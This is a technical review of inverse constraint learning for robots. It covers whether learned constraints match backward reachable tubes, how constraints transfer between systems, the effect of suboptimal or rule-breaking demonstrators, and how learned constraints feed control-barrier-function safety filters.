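The lemma does not determine which of the two sets an algorithm will return. Qadri and colleagues answer this for the game that Kim and colleagues devised, in which one player trains a policy and the other looks for a constraint that separates that policy from the demonstrator. They prove that, under ideal conditions, a single round recovers the tube.

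In that round the learner has no constraint yet, so its policy $\hat\pi_0$ pursues the reward freely. The constraint player then looks for a function $c$ that gives higher values to the states this policy visits than to the states the demonstrator visits. If $\rho$ is the frequency with which a policy visits a state, the best such function is

$$\hat c_1(s)=\log\frac{\rho^{\hat\pi_0}(s)}{\rho^{\pi_E}(s)} .$$

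A state that the free policy visits twice as often as the demonstrator gets a value of about 0.7. The inferred constraint consists of the states that the free policy visits but the demonstrator never visits, which get an infinite value.

The proof that they are exactly the tube assumes that both policies maximise entropy as well as reward. The free policy then visits every state at least occasionally, including those just before a crash. The demonstrator visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally but never enters it. The proof also assumes an exact solver, which finds the best policy, has error-free visiting frequencies and can represent any function of the state.

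The result depends mostly on these assumptions. When the demonstrator covers the whole safe region, the unvisited states are exactly the unsafe ones, so the trivial solution of banning everything unseen is correct, and the nominal reward hardly matters. With thinner coverage, the same calculation also bans safe states that the demonstrator happened not to visit.

Full coverage can fail even with unlimited data. For example, a robot may be forbidden to enter a lake that has an island in it. A robot on the island could stay there safely, so the island is outside the tube. But a demonstrator who starts on the shore can't reach the island without crossing the water, so the learner will classify the island as forbidden along with the lake.

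Using several tasks makes the coverage assumption more realistic, because the demonstrations only have to cover the safe region together. Qadri and colleagues replace the single visiting frequency with the sum over all tasks, and the proof still holds. A demonstration that started on the island would also solve that problem.

Yang and Sibai, whose barrier-function method relies on this theorem, describe another way coverage can be incomplete. Their method assumes that the demonstrator follows a known reference controller except where safety requires a change. If the demonstrator departs from it for some other reason, the learner's policy will visit safe states that the demonstrator skipped, and the learned set will be too large.

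### A car that can't always back away

Qadri and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated Dubins car, a simple vehicle model whose state is its position and heading. The car had to drive between various start and goal points without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. Its nominal forward speed was 0.6, and the controls adjusted that speed and set the turning rate. The speed adjustment and turning rate were each limited to ±1.5 in an agile version and ±0.7 in a less agile one. A disturbance could push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

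These limits explain why the two versions have different tubes. Facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest possible push of about 0.85. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so a strong push can drive it into the obstacle from further away.

The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning with full information about the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations over varied start and goal positions and ran the multi-task game for five rounds. They limited the constraint network's output to between −1 and 1, so no state could get an infinite value, and counted a state as unsafe if its value was above 0.6.

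For comparison, they computed each car's true tube with a numerical solver, which starts from the distance to the obstacle and works backwards in time on a grid of eight million points until the answer stops changing. The computed tube was larger for the less agile car, and plots of the learned sets resembled the computed tubes for both cars.

They also charted four classification scores, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Accuracy is the share of all states labelled correctly, precision is the share of states labelled unsafe that really are, recall is the share of unsafe states labelled unsafe, and F1 combines precision and recall. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to sparse coverage of parts of the state space. They stopped at about 200 tasks because each one requires training a complete policy inside the game.

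The scores are weaker evidence than the plots. The text uses them as evidence that the learned set matches the tube, but the caption describes them as a comparison with the true failure set. If the learned set is the tube, its precision against the failure set should be lower, because the tube includes states where no failure has happened yet. Scoring the learned set against both the tube and the failure set would have been a more direct test.

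Thin coverage alone could also make the learned set larger than the obstacle. The learned set also changed with the car's agility much as the computed tube did, which is better evidence that the two are related. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one obstacle and a system with only three state dimensions.

The agile car may also explain why the difference had attracted little attention. When a system can stop or turn away almost immediately, its tube is nearly the same as its failure set. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly used agile systems, so the learned constraint appeared to be the failure set itself.

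### The same boundary in a planner and in a filter

The harm a borrowed boundary does depends on what uses it. A planner that looks at whole trajectories can work out the states from which it could no longer avoid a given set, if it has a correct model of its own car. A simple filter checks only whether the next state would cross the boundary. Yang and Sibai use this kind of check as a shortcut during training. They simulate each candidate control for one short interval, discard those that end in a forbidden state, and choose the remaining one closest to the reference.

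The table shows where each car starts braking if it approaches the wall at 10 m/s and the time steps are very short.

| Set to avoid | Car that uses it | With a next-state filter | With a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure set | Brakes at 5 m/s² | At the wall, too late | 10 m |
| Failure set | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² | At the wall, too late | 20 m |
| Tube of the 5 m/s² car | Brakes at 5 m/s² | 10 m | 10 m |
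| Tube of the 5 m/s² car | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² | 10 m, too late | 20 m |
| Tube of the 2.5 m/s² car | Brakes at 5 m/s² | 20 m | 20 m |

The tube is much the better set for a next-state filter, as long as it comes from the same car. The filter doesn't have to look further ahead because the boundary already accounts for what happens later. With the other car's tube, the car can reach a state where the filter permits no action. In the fourth row, the filter first rejects an action when the car is 10 m from the wall, and the car then hits the wall at about 7 m/s despite full braking.

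A planner can correct a boundary that is too small for its car but not one that is too large. In the last row, the planner cannot infer that the first car could safely have gone closer. Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion about moving a constraint from a less agile system to a more agile one, and add that the learned constraint may leave the new system no permitted way to do its task.

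They also conclude that a planner will be too cautious when the constraint moves from a moderately agile system to a less agile one. This doesn't follow from their own assumptions, under which the more agile system's tube lies inside the less agile system's. From any state where the less agile car can still stay safe, it can drive without ever entering its own tube. The same driving also avoids the smaller tube, so the planner doesn't need to forbid that state. The fourth row is consistent with this, since the planner starts braking at exactly the second car's own stopping distance.

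The planner can be too cautious if neither tube contains the other, for example when one car has better brakes and the other better steering. It must then avoid states from which the first car could not recover, even if the second could steer out of them.

The result also exposes a gap in Yue and colleagues' transfer guarantee for hard constraints. The guarantee covers only violations common to both environments, but continuing at 10 m/s when 15 m from the wall is acceptable for the first car and fatal for the second.

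### Starting from the failure set

Someone who knows the failure set can compute a tube for each new system. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter of this kind for robots, which uses a learned world model to predict what will happen and assigns a value to each state. If the value is negative, the robot can no longer avoid the failure set. Otherwise, some action can still keep it out.

This computation used to be very hard for systems with many state dimensions, but neural networks have made it easier. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) trains one network for 5.2 hours and applies it to new obstacle layouts, whereas training a separate network for each layout took 2.4 to 48 minutes. In a comparison on eight layouts, the single network labeled no unsafe states as safe, but it recovered less of the safe region around rectangular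 obstacles, with a score of 0.93 against 0.98 or more.

The failure set is better for reuse, but demonstrations from a single system don't separate it from the tube. Qadri and colleagues compare the failure set to a reward function and the tube to a value function, which also counts future rewards. A value function makes it easier to choose the next action, but it is harder to transfer because it depends on the dynamics.

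### Describing the constraint in other terms

One way around the problem is to limit which variables the constraint can use. Whether a car is in the tube, and so can no longer avoid the wall, depends on its speed as well as its position. If the learner can ban only positions, it can't represent "too fast to stop from here". A single slow approach to the wall shows the nearby positions are allowed, so the inferred ban shrinks towards the wall.

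This probably helped Anwar and colleagues transfer the Ant robot's constraint, retrained on position alone, to the point-like robot. The second robot's newly trained policy could learn how early to turn. Cho and colleagues reused a contact rule on a real robot arm, where a new policy likewise determined the details of the movement.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization* (2023) separates the constraint from the task by inferring a reward for the task and treating what is left over as a soft constraint that should apply to other tasks. But if all the demonstrations come from the same robot, the constraint can still include that robot's stopping distance.

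Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics, as is common when researchers infer rewards. Distance from the wall is one such feature. Another option for the cars is the distance to the wall minus the car's own stopping distance. The boundary is then zero for both cars, so it transfers exactly, even to a next-state filter. But someone has to realise that braking is what matters and know how well each car brakes. For a walking robot, working out the equivalent feature could be as hard as computing the tube.

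### Combining constraints from different systems

Another proposal from Qadri and colleagues is to collect demonstrations under several kinds of dynamics, learn a constraint for each, and ban only the states that all the constraints ban. Every tube contains the failure set, so if each learned constraint is exact, their intersection contains it too:

$$\mathcal F\ \subseteq\ \bigcap_i \mathrm{BRT}_i(\mathcal F).$$

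The two sides are equal only if, for every state outside the failure set, at least one of the systems could still have escaped. The two cars don't meet this condition. The tube of the car with better brakes lies inside the other car's tube, so the intersection is just the inner tube, and the other car's demonstrations add nothing.

Systems with different strengths are more informative. Suppose the obstacle is a post, and one car can only brake while another has weak brakes but swerves well. The first needs 10 m to stop at 10 m/s and 2.5 m at 5 m/s. The second needs, say, 6 m and 3 m to swerve clear at those speeds. The intersection of their tubes extends only 6 m from the post at the higher speed and 2.5 m at the lower one, so it fits the post more closely than either tube alone.

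Intersection also removes a spurious ban if even one constraint correctly permits the state, which would help with thin coverage. But it keeps a real ban only if every constraint includes it. If each of ten learned constraints independently had a 5% chance of missing a particular hazard, their intersection would miss it about 40% of the time.

Qadri and colleagues left testing the proposal to future work. The closest later result concerns rewards, where demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve a similar ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which dynamics to choose when each demonstration is hard to collect. For example, a laboratory can easily change an object's friction or mass but needs a skilled operator to record each demonstration.

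Villin and colleagues' method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly requests a demonstration under the dynamics that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that after $n$ rounds, the loss from using the learned reward under any of these dynamics shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, regardless of how many dynamics are available. In their experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

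The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator has no hidden constraint, so it doesn't apply directly to Qadri and colleagues' proposal. One could use a similar strategy for constraints by looking for a system that could escape from the states still in doubt. For example, to find out whether being 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s is harmful in itself, one would record a car that can stop within that distance.

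## What happens when the demonstrator is suboptimal or breaks the rule?

Recording a second car helps the learner only if its driver brakes well and keeps off the wall. Demonstrators can go wrong in four ways, and the resulting errors are not all in the same direction.

A demonstrator who breaks the rule makes forbidden places look safe, so the learner misses a real constraint. A demonstrator who is too cautious, or who follows a habit, leaves harmless options unused, and the learner infers a spurious constraint. Random error can cause either mistake, since a careless driver may stray onto a forbidden road or miss a good permitted one. A demonstrator whose goal differs from the one the learner assumes usually causes a spurious constraint, as with the driver who avoided a noisy road. But the mismatch can also hide a real constraint, because a learner that wrongly believes nobody would want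 to use a certain road won't infer a ban when nobody uses it.

Missing a real ban is usually more dangerous than inferring a false one, because a robot that misses a ban may do the harm that the rule was meant to prevent. A false ban mostly lowers the robot's reward.

### One trip down a forbidden road

In the three-route example, routes A, B and C have rewards of −2, −3 and −4, and $\beta$ is 1. Suppose that A is forbidden and nine of ten runs use B, but on the tenth the driver is late and takes A. A hard ban on A gives that run, and therefore all ten together, a probability of zero, so maximum-likelihood inference rejects the ban and would still reject it after another thousand runs on B.

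Yet the recordings contain strong evidence of a rule, because a driver who was free to use A would have taken it on about two runs in three. A learner can use this evidence if its model allows for lapses. For example, it might assume that a driver who knows the rule ignores it on 5% of runs and then chooses freely. Such a driver takes A on about 3% of runs, and the ten recorded runs are about 700 times as probable under a ban with these lapses as under no ban. But someone has to supply the 5%, or the learner has to estimate it from the same recordings.

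Neural methods have some tolerance of this kind built in, because they give each step a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. In Anwar and colleagues' method, A's score ideally settles where the trained policy uses A as often as the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator takes A on a share $s$ of runs and B on the rest, and C's score has fallen to zero, then A's score settles at

$$\zeta_A=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{s}{1-s}\,e^{-1}\Big).$$

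| Share of runs on A | Hard ban on A | Neural score for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Possible | 0 |
| 10% | Ruled out | 0.04 |
| 20% | Ruled out | 0.09 |
| 50% | Ruled out | 0.37 |
| 80% | Ruled out | 1 |

Even when half the runs break the rule, A's score stays below 0.5, so A still looks more forbidden than allowed. The evidence against A disappears when A's share reaches 73%, the rate at which a free driver would choose A over B.

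### Tests with rule-breaking data

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern on simulated robots. The researchers inserted random actions while recording the demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs contained a violation. They then trained four methods on this data: a plain classifier, the GAIL variant, Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method and VICRL.

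As the share of rule-breaking runs grew, the trained policies broke the rule significantly more often and earned less reward. The classifier and the GAIL variant were affected most. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, although its performance dropped sharply when 80% of the runs broke the rule. The researchers left developing a method robust to such data to future work.

Although the maximum-entropy method held up best, its policy broke the rule in 40% of HalfCheetah test runs even with clean demonstrations, while the GAIL variant and VICRL had no violations. The maximum-entropy method may have changed least partly because it had less room to get worse.

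The random actions also make the demonstrator act clumsily as well as break the rule. A clumsy violation often earns little reward. A forbidden shortcut taken to save time is more misleading, because the recording looks just like that of someone who was allowed to take it.

### Three runs and the wrong β

Now suppose nothing is forbidden and the driver is careless, with a true $\beta$ of 0.3. The driver makes three runs and never uses A. The learner assumes a $\beta$ of 3.

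| | True $\beta$ of 0.3 | Assumed $\beta$ of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A on one run | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Chance that three runs all avoid A | 18% | 0.01% |
| Odds in favour of a ban | 5.6 to 1 | 8,200 to 1 |
| Reduction in divergence from banning A | 0.57 | 3.0 |

This driver could easily avoid A on three runs by chance, but the learner treats those runs as near-proof of a ban because it overestimates the driver's competence. Underestimating competence is also dangerous, because a learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 0.3 would attribute a careful driver's avoidance of A to chance and might miss a real ban.

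The stopping threshold offers little protection. With Scobee and Sastry's threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would ban A under either value of $\beta$, because the threshold is not adjusted for the small number of runs. With a threshold of 2, the highest that Shah and colleagues tried, the algorithm would still ban A under the assumed $\beta$, though not under the true one.

Treating $\beta$ as unknown helps. Careless drivers also take bad routes, so a run on C is a sign of carelessness. If the learner initially considers $\beta = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$ equally likely, three runs on B favour a ban by about 31 to 1, and two runs on B with one on C favour it by only about 7 to 1, both far below 8,200 to 1.

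### Allowing for a clumsy demonstrator

Chou and colleagues' 2018 method allows for suboptimal demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstration costs at most $1+\delta$ times as much as the best safe trajectory. A path that costs only slightly less than the demonstration may therefore be a safe one that the demonstrator failed to find. Only paths that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ must break the rule.

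In the ten-metre wall example, this allowance shrinks the section of wall that is certain to have no gap. Without it, the walker's detour of 2.83 metres rules out a gap in the first two metres. If the walker may have gone up to 10% further than necessary, the detour rules out only routes through the wall shorter than 2.57 metres, so the section that is certainly closed runs from the 0.2-metre mark to the 1.8-metre mark. With an allowance of 40%, that section is 29 centimetres wide. Above about 41%, the detour rules out nothing, because even the straight line through the wall is too long to count as evidence.

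Chou and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the doubtful paths and gives each one a probability of being unsafe. They tested it on demonstrations from people steering a simulated car around a box and between some trees. A path whose cost was below 90% of the demonstration's counted as certainly unsafe, and the probability fell steadily to zero at 100%. The resulting map had the highest error of all their experiments. They had expected this because the method was bound to mislabel some paths.

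Both versions need an estimate of how far the demonstrator is from optimal. Chou and colleagues still require every demonstration to satisfy all the constraints, so neither version allows for rule-breaking.

Methods based on the KKT conditions provide a rough check on the demonstrator's competence, because the residual stays higher when the demonstrations aren't optimal. Papadimitriou and Li observed this with a simulated robot arm. They planned optimal movements using a simplified model of the arm, then had a controller steer the gripper towards each planned point in turn. The gripper only came close to these points, so its movements were not optimal under that model. The method still estimated the constraints well, even from a single demonstration, but with a higher residual than for the planned movements. A high residual is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the demonstrator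 was clumsy or wanted something else.

Papadimitriou and Li also added small errors to the recorded positions in a navigation task. Ten demonstrations gave more accurate results than one, with or without these errors. The advantage might not last with larger errors, because their method requires every recorded position to lie on the safe side of the inferred edge. The inferred edge therefore has to move outwards to include any reading beyond the true edge. If a demonstrator keeps touching the true edge and the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of one centimetre, the furthest of ten readings will lie about 1.5 centimetres beyond it on average, and the furthest of a thousand about 3.2 centimetres.

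### A better policy from a wrong constraint

To test random error, Kim and colleagues repeated their two experiments with the simulated robot Ant, one with a speed limit and one with a boundary line, and added independent Gaussian noise to the demonstrator's action at every time step. The learner had recovered both constraints almost exactly from the original demonstrator, but it did not recover the true constraint from the noisy one. The policy it trained still earned more reward than the noisy demonstrator and was just as safe.

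This fits Kim and colleagues' theory. Their guarantee for a single task compares the learner with the demonstrator and doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal, a point they credit to an anonymous reviewer. Noise lowers the demonstrator's reward, so a learner with steadier movements can earn more without breaking the rule more often. Identifying the constraint is harder, because the conditions for identifying it require demonstrators who earn as much reward as the rule allows. A robot that wobbles earns less than that, so its demonstrations show less precisely where the limit lies.

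Randomness in the environment can even reduce how often a learner violates constraints. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* added noise to the robots' responses to commands. A moderate amount reduced violations for the maximum-entropy method and the classifier, apparently because it had the side effect of making their learned constraints stricter. Stricter constraints may also ban more behaviour that is harmless.

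### As safe as an unsafe demonstrator

Kim and colleagues' single-task guarantee is that the learned policy will be "just as safe as the demonstrator", which is reassuring only if the demonstrator was safe. If a driver runs a red light on three trips in a hundred, a policy that does the same still satisfies the guarantee.

The policy may also use this allowance more dangerously than the driver did. The driver's three lapses might have happened through inattention at empty junctions. Training a policy to maximise reward favours running the lights that save the most time, which may be the ones at busy junctions. If the cost function assigns the same cost to running any red light, both kinds of driving have the same total cost.

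The multi-task version is stricter, but a violation can do more damage to it. It holds the learner to a cost limit of zero and considers only constraints under which the demonstrator's average total cost is zero or less on every task. When costs are never negative, one lapse on one task removes the true constraint from the candidates, and the learner must then choose among constraints that permit the lapse.

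### What a soft budget can absorb

Gaurav and colleagues designed their soft constraints partly to handle occasional violations in the demonstrations. A soft constraint only has to hold on average, so a driver who takes A on one run in ten is consistent with a cost of 1 for A and a budget of 0.1.

A smaller budget does not necessarily make the learner stricter. With a budget of 0.05, the learner can fit the same recordings by lowering A's cost to 0.5, and the resulting policy may still take A on one run in ten. A larger budget can let the policy take A more often than the driver did. Gaurav and colleagues' network can't assign a cost above 1, so with a budget of 0.2 and no costs on the other routes, the policy may take A on one run in five, compared with the driver's one in ten.

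A soft budget therefore stops a lapse from erasing the constraint, but it also treats the lapse as permitted. For the learned policy to be safer than the driver, someone has to decide that the trip on A was a mistake and impose a stricter limit. The recordings can't show whether it was a mistake, because a rule that allows A on 10% of runs produces the same data as a total ban that the driver breaks on 10% of runs.

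The budget doesn't correct for clumsiness or excessive caution either. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given suboptimal demonstrations, their method would learn a different constraint under which those demonstrations are optimal. If a driver overlooks a short cut, for example, the method would learn a constraint that discourages taking it.

### Asking someone to rank the demonstrations

In Papadimitriou and Brown's method, PBICRL, a person adds information that the recordings alone can't supply by sorting the demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. PBICRL then treats each demonstration as preferable to every demonstration in a worse group. Sorting 180 demonstrations into three equal groups gives 10,800 comparisons without anyone having to make them one at a time.

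PBICRL models the reward as the known nominal reward plus an unknown penalty for each of several features, and each penalty has a switch that turns it on or off. Let $\bar R_i$ be the average reward per time step in demonstration $i$. The probability that a person prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar R_j}} .$$

When the margin $m$ is zero, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It can represent that one demonstration is better than another, but not that it is far better. With a positive margin, the penalties have to separate the groups more widely before the ranking becomes probable. With $\beta=1$ and no margin, a difference of 2 in average reward makes the preference 88% likely. With a margin of 2, the same difference makes it only 50% likely, and it takes a difference of 4 to reach 88%.

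At each step of the search, PBICRL makes a small random change, either flipping one switch or altering one penalty. It keeps any change that makes the person's rankings more probable, and sometimes keeps one that makes them less probable so that the search doesn't get stuck.

In one test, a simulated point had to reach a goal while avoiding an orange area with a penalty of 10 and a red area with a penalty of 100. With 60 demonstrations in each group and no margins, PBICRL correctly identified both areas as constraints. A comparison method without the switches also gave weight to features unrelated to the constraints. PBICRL's penalty estimates improved once it accounted for the gap between bad and very bad being about four times the gap between good and bad.

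Papadimitriou and Brown then placed a hidden boundary in front of two simulated robots, at 8 units for HalfCheetah and 10 for Ant. The table compares PBICRL with Gaurav and colleagues' soft-constraint method. The typical error is the square root of the reported mean squared error.

| | PBICRL | Soft-constraint method |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the boundary, HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Typical error in the boundary, Ant | 0.4 | 10.2 |
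| Running time, HalfCheetah | 55 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| Running time, Ant | 53 minutes | 6.3 hours |

The soft-constraint method tended to put the boundary near the robots' starting points, which would leave them almost no room to move. But it received 200 supposedly good demonstrations, some of which broke the rule, while PBICRL received 100 good demonstrations and 100 bad ones, labelled as such. The difference in results is probably due more to the labels than to the algorithms.

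The labels require someone to produce bad demonstrations, which may be unacceptable on real equipment, and someone to recognise them as bad. In the navigation test, the fourfold gap matched the true rewards, so the result doesn't show how well the method works when a person misjudges how serious a violation is. If the person ranking the demonstrations shares the driver's mistaken belief, such as that A is closed, the ranking will reinforce the spurious ban.

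### Separate models for different aims

A group of demonstrators may all be skilled and obedient and still mislead a learner that assumes they want the same thing. Shah and colleagues' method, MOCI, deals with this by estimating which type of demonstrator produced each recording. If type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the demonstrators and has reward weights $w_k$, and $C$ is the current set of bans, the probability that recording $\tau_i$ came from type $k$ is

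$$\gamma_{i,k}=\frac{\pi_k\,P(\tau_i\mid C,w_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,P(\tau_i\mid C,w_j)} .$$

Suppose half the drivers in the three-route example want speed and the other half want scenery. For the scenery drivers, the rewards are reversed to −4 for A and −2 for C. With no bans, a run on C has an 88% chance of coming from a scenery driver, while a run on B is equally likely to come from either type. MOCI weights the recordings by these probabilities when it revises each type's reward.

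The types matter because avoiding A is good evidence of a ban only if the driver would otherwise want A. If ten drivers who want speed make one run each and all avoid A, the odds of a ban are about 57,000 to 1. If five of the ten want scenery, the odds fall to about 380 to 1, since those five would rarely have used A anyway. A learner that assumes everyone wants speed will overstate the odds in the second case by a factor of about 150.

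In the control experiment by Shah and colleagues, the second type made little difference to the inferred constraint. The share of correct bans rose by about one percentage point, and the share of forbidden states found rose by two. Both gains were much smaller than the variation between the simulated datasets. The benefit might be larger where one type has no reason to go near the forbidden area.

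The learned rewards also show that MOCI doesn't fully separate preferences from rules. In the grid world, it banned the water tiles but also gave water a negative reward for both types, so the ban and the rewards both account for the same avoidance. If someone lifted the ban but kept the rewards, they would still discourage entering the water.

MOCI requires the number of types in advance. With too few, it combines different aims into one distorted reward, and with too many, it splits a single aim into redundant types. It also doesn't help with rule-breaking because, like the older maximum-likelihood method, it never bans a state that any demonstrator has visited.

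### When more data helps

The next table shows how likely a learner is to reach the wrong conclusion if it assumes $\beta=1$ and bans A whenever A is absent from the recordings.

| Demonstrator | Wrong conclusion | 3 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless ($\beta=0.3$), A open | A is banned | 18% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |
| Dislikes A by 3 units, A open | A is banned | 75% | 39% | Under 0.01% |
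| Always takes B from habit, A open | A is banned | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Breaks a real ban on 2% of runs | A is allowed | 6% | 18% | 87% |

The careless driver and the driver with a mild preference will each use A eventually, so more data corrects the mistaken inferences drawn from their demonstrations. Similarly, in Shah and colleagues' grid world, the false positive rate fell as they added demonstrations, then levelled off.

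Habit is different, because every further run repeats the same misleading evidence and makes the learner more confident in its error. Three runs on B favour a ban by about 27 to 1, and ten runs by about 57,000 to 1. A strong dislike of A has almost the same effect. Comparing the learner's behaviour with the demonstrator's may not expose the mistake. In the seven-by-seven grid worlds of *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most methods learned policies that closely matched the demonstrator's, but the constraints they recovered usually covered more than the true ones.

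If the learner uses hard constraints, more data makes occasional rule-breaking a bigger problem, because each run is another chance for a violation, and a single violation makes the learner drop the ban. More data helps if the learner allows for lapses. A driver not bound by the rule would take A in about 67 of a hundred runs, so seeing only two such trips is clear evidence of the rule. This no longer works when violations are routine.

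New tasks may reveal more than repetitions of the old one. On a robot arm with seven joints, learning from tasks chosen by Qiu and colleagues' algorithm wrongly banned fewer safe places and wrongly allowed fewer unsafe ones than learning from random tasks. A well-chosen task might also expose a habit by increasing the reward lost by following it. If A becomes worth 5 more, a driver who avoided it only out of habit may start to use it. But the demonstrator still has to obey the rule on the new task. This is still a standard assumption, which Zhang and colleagues also make in their October 2026 method.

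A new demonstrator can also help if the learner can interpret the result. Suppose nine drivers always avoid A, so the learner infers that A is banned, and then a tenth driver takes it. If the nine avoided A out of habit, the learner is right to drop the ban, but if A is closed, dropping it removes a real constraint. The recordings are identical in both cases, so the learner needs other information to tell them apart, such as a person who can say whether the tenth trip was a bad one.

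## How does an inferred constraint become a filter that changes actions?

A learned constraint labels states as allowed or forbidden. A safety filter applies it to a controller's choices by checking each proposed action against the constraint. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the filter is independent of the policy that proposes the actions, so one filter can check the actions of many different controllers.

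### Why labels are not enough

A filter needs a set of safe states in which every state has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. The set of all states outside the failure set doesn't qualify, because it includes states such as a car that hasn't hit a wall but is moving too fast to stop in time. Control engineers call a set forward invariant under a controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it under that controller.

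*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the allowable states, where nothing bad has happened, from a smaller safe set that a controller can keep the system inside. The two can differ because brakes and motors have limits, or because an action takes time to affect the quantity that matters. Braking, for example, changes a car's speed at once but its position only later.

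If constraint learning recovers the backward reachable tube, as *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* argues, then the states outside the tube form the largest set in which the system can always stay safe. Perfect labels of these states would therefore suit a filter well. Real labels contain errors, though, and one mislabelled patch near the edge can leave the filter with no permitted action. Labels also change abruptly from safe to unsafe, whereas a function that falls gradually as danger approaches gives the filter time to act.

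### The barrier condition

A control barrier function (CBF) $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Suppose the state changes at the rate $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $f$ describes what the system does by itself and $g$ describes the effect of the control $u$. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if

$$\sup_{u\in U}\ \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h(x)\big)$$

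at every state in the region of interest. The left side is the fastest rise in $h$, or the slowest fall, that the available controls $U$ can produce. The function $\alpha$ is increasing and equals zero at zero, and the simplest choice is to multiply $h$ by a positive number. Deep inside the set, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

Ames and colleagues state the main theorem that if the slope of $h$ is never zero on the edge, any sufficiently smooth controller that respects this inequality keeps the system in the set forever. Outside the set, the inequality requires $h$ to rise, so the controller also brings the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. Some earlier definitions required that $h$ never fall anywhere, which is stricter than safety needs because it stops a robot from approaching an obstacle even when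 there is plenty of room.

### The closest permitted action

Many actions may satisfy the inequality. The usual filter picks the one closest to the action $u_{\text{ref}}$ that the controller proposed:

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u\in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{ref}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance subject to an inequality that is linear in $u$. Computers can solve such problems fast enough to solve a new one at every control step.

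Suppose a point moves towards a wall and its controller sets its speed $u$ directly. If $h$ is the point's distance from the wall in metres, $h$ falls at the rate $u$. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the filter allows any speed up to $h$ metres per second. If the controller always proposes 3 m/s, the filter leaves the speed unchanged until the point is 3 m from the wall. At 2 m the filter cuts the speed to 2 m/s, and at 1 m to 1 m/s, so the point keeps getting closer to the wall but never reaches it. With $\alpha(h)=5h$, the filter would start slowing the point only 60 cm from the wall, and would slow it more sharply.

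A car is harder to handle because its control is the braking rate $a$, here between 0 and 5 m/s². Distance $d$ alone no longer works as a barrier function because it falls at the car's speed $v$, which braking can't change immediately. Subtracting the stopping distance gives $h=d-v^2/10$, which changes at the rate $v(a/5-1)$. Full braking holds $h$ steady, so a permitted action exists everywhere in the set. The table shows what the filter requires at 10 m/s with $\alpha(h)=h$.

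| Distance from the wall | $h$ | Least braking the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 9 m | −1 | 5.5 m/s², more than the car has |

Ames and colleagues describe a general way to find such a function. They choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and define $h(x)$ as the smallest safety margin that occurs during the manoeuvre if it starts at $x$. For the car this gives exactly $d-v^2/10$. For complicated machines, researchers have to simulate the manoeuvre and estimate how the result varies with the starting state, which takes much more computation as the number of dimensions grows. They therefore often train a neural network to represent $h$. Training it normally requires examples of states labelled safe or unsafe, and an inferred constraint can supply those labels.

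### Training a barrier from demonstrations

Yang and Sibai call their method ICL-CBF. It takes a set of safe demonstrations, a model of the dynamics, and a reference controller that pursues the task and ignores safety. The reference controller does the job that the nominal reward does in other methods, because it shows what the demonstrator would have done without the hidden rule. Two neural networks, a constraint $\hat c$ and a barrier $B$, start at zero everywhere, and training repeats these steps:

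1. Run the reference controller in simulation from random starting states.
2. Label each state it visits as unsafe if $\hat c(x)$ is at least a threshold $\delta$, and as safe otherwise.
3. Train $B$ to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier condition on recorded steps from one safe state to another.
4. Run the reference controller again, this time with a quadratic program based on $B$ as its filter.
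5. Train $\hat c$ towards 1 on the states in these filtered runs and towards −1 on the demonstrated states.

In the first round, every state counts as safe, so the reference controller drives straight through the obstacle that the demonstrator went around. Step 5 then raises $\hat c$ inside the obstacle, and the next barrier steers the system away from it. The procedure adapts the learning game of Kim and colleagues, using the filter instead of a policy that would need reinforcement learning in each round.

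The method requires known dynamics because training the barrier and solving the quadratic program both use $f$ and $g$. Zhang and colleagues learn the dynamics instead, but their method produces a constraint and does not produce a barrier.

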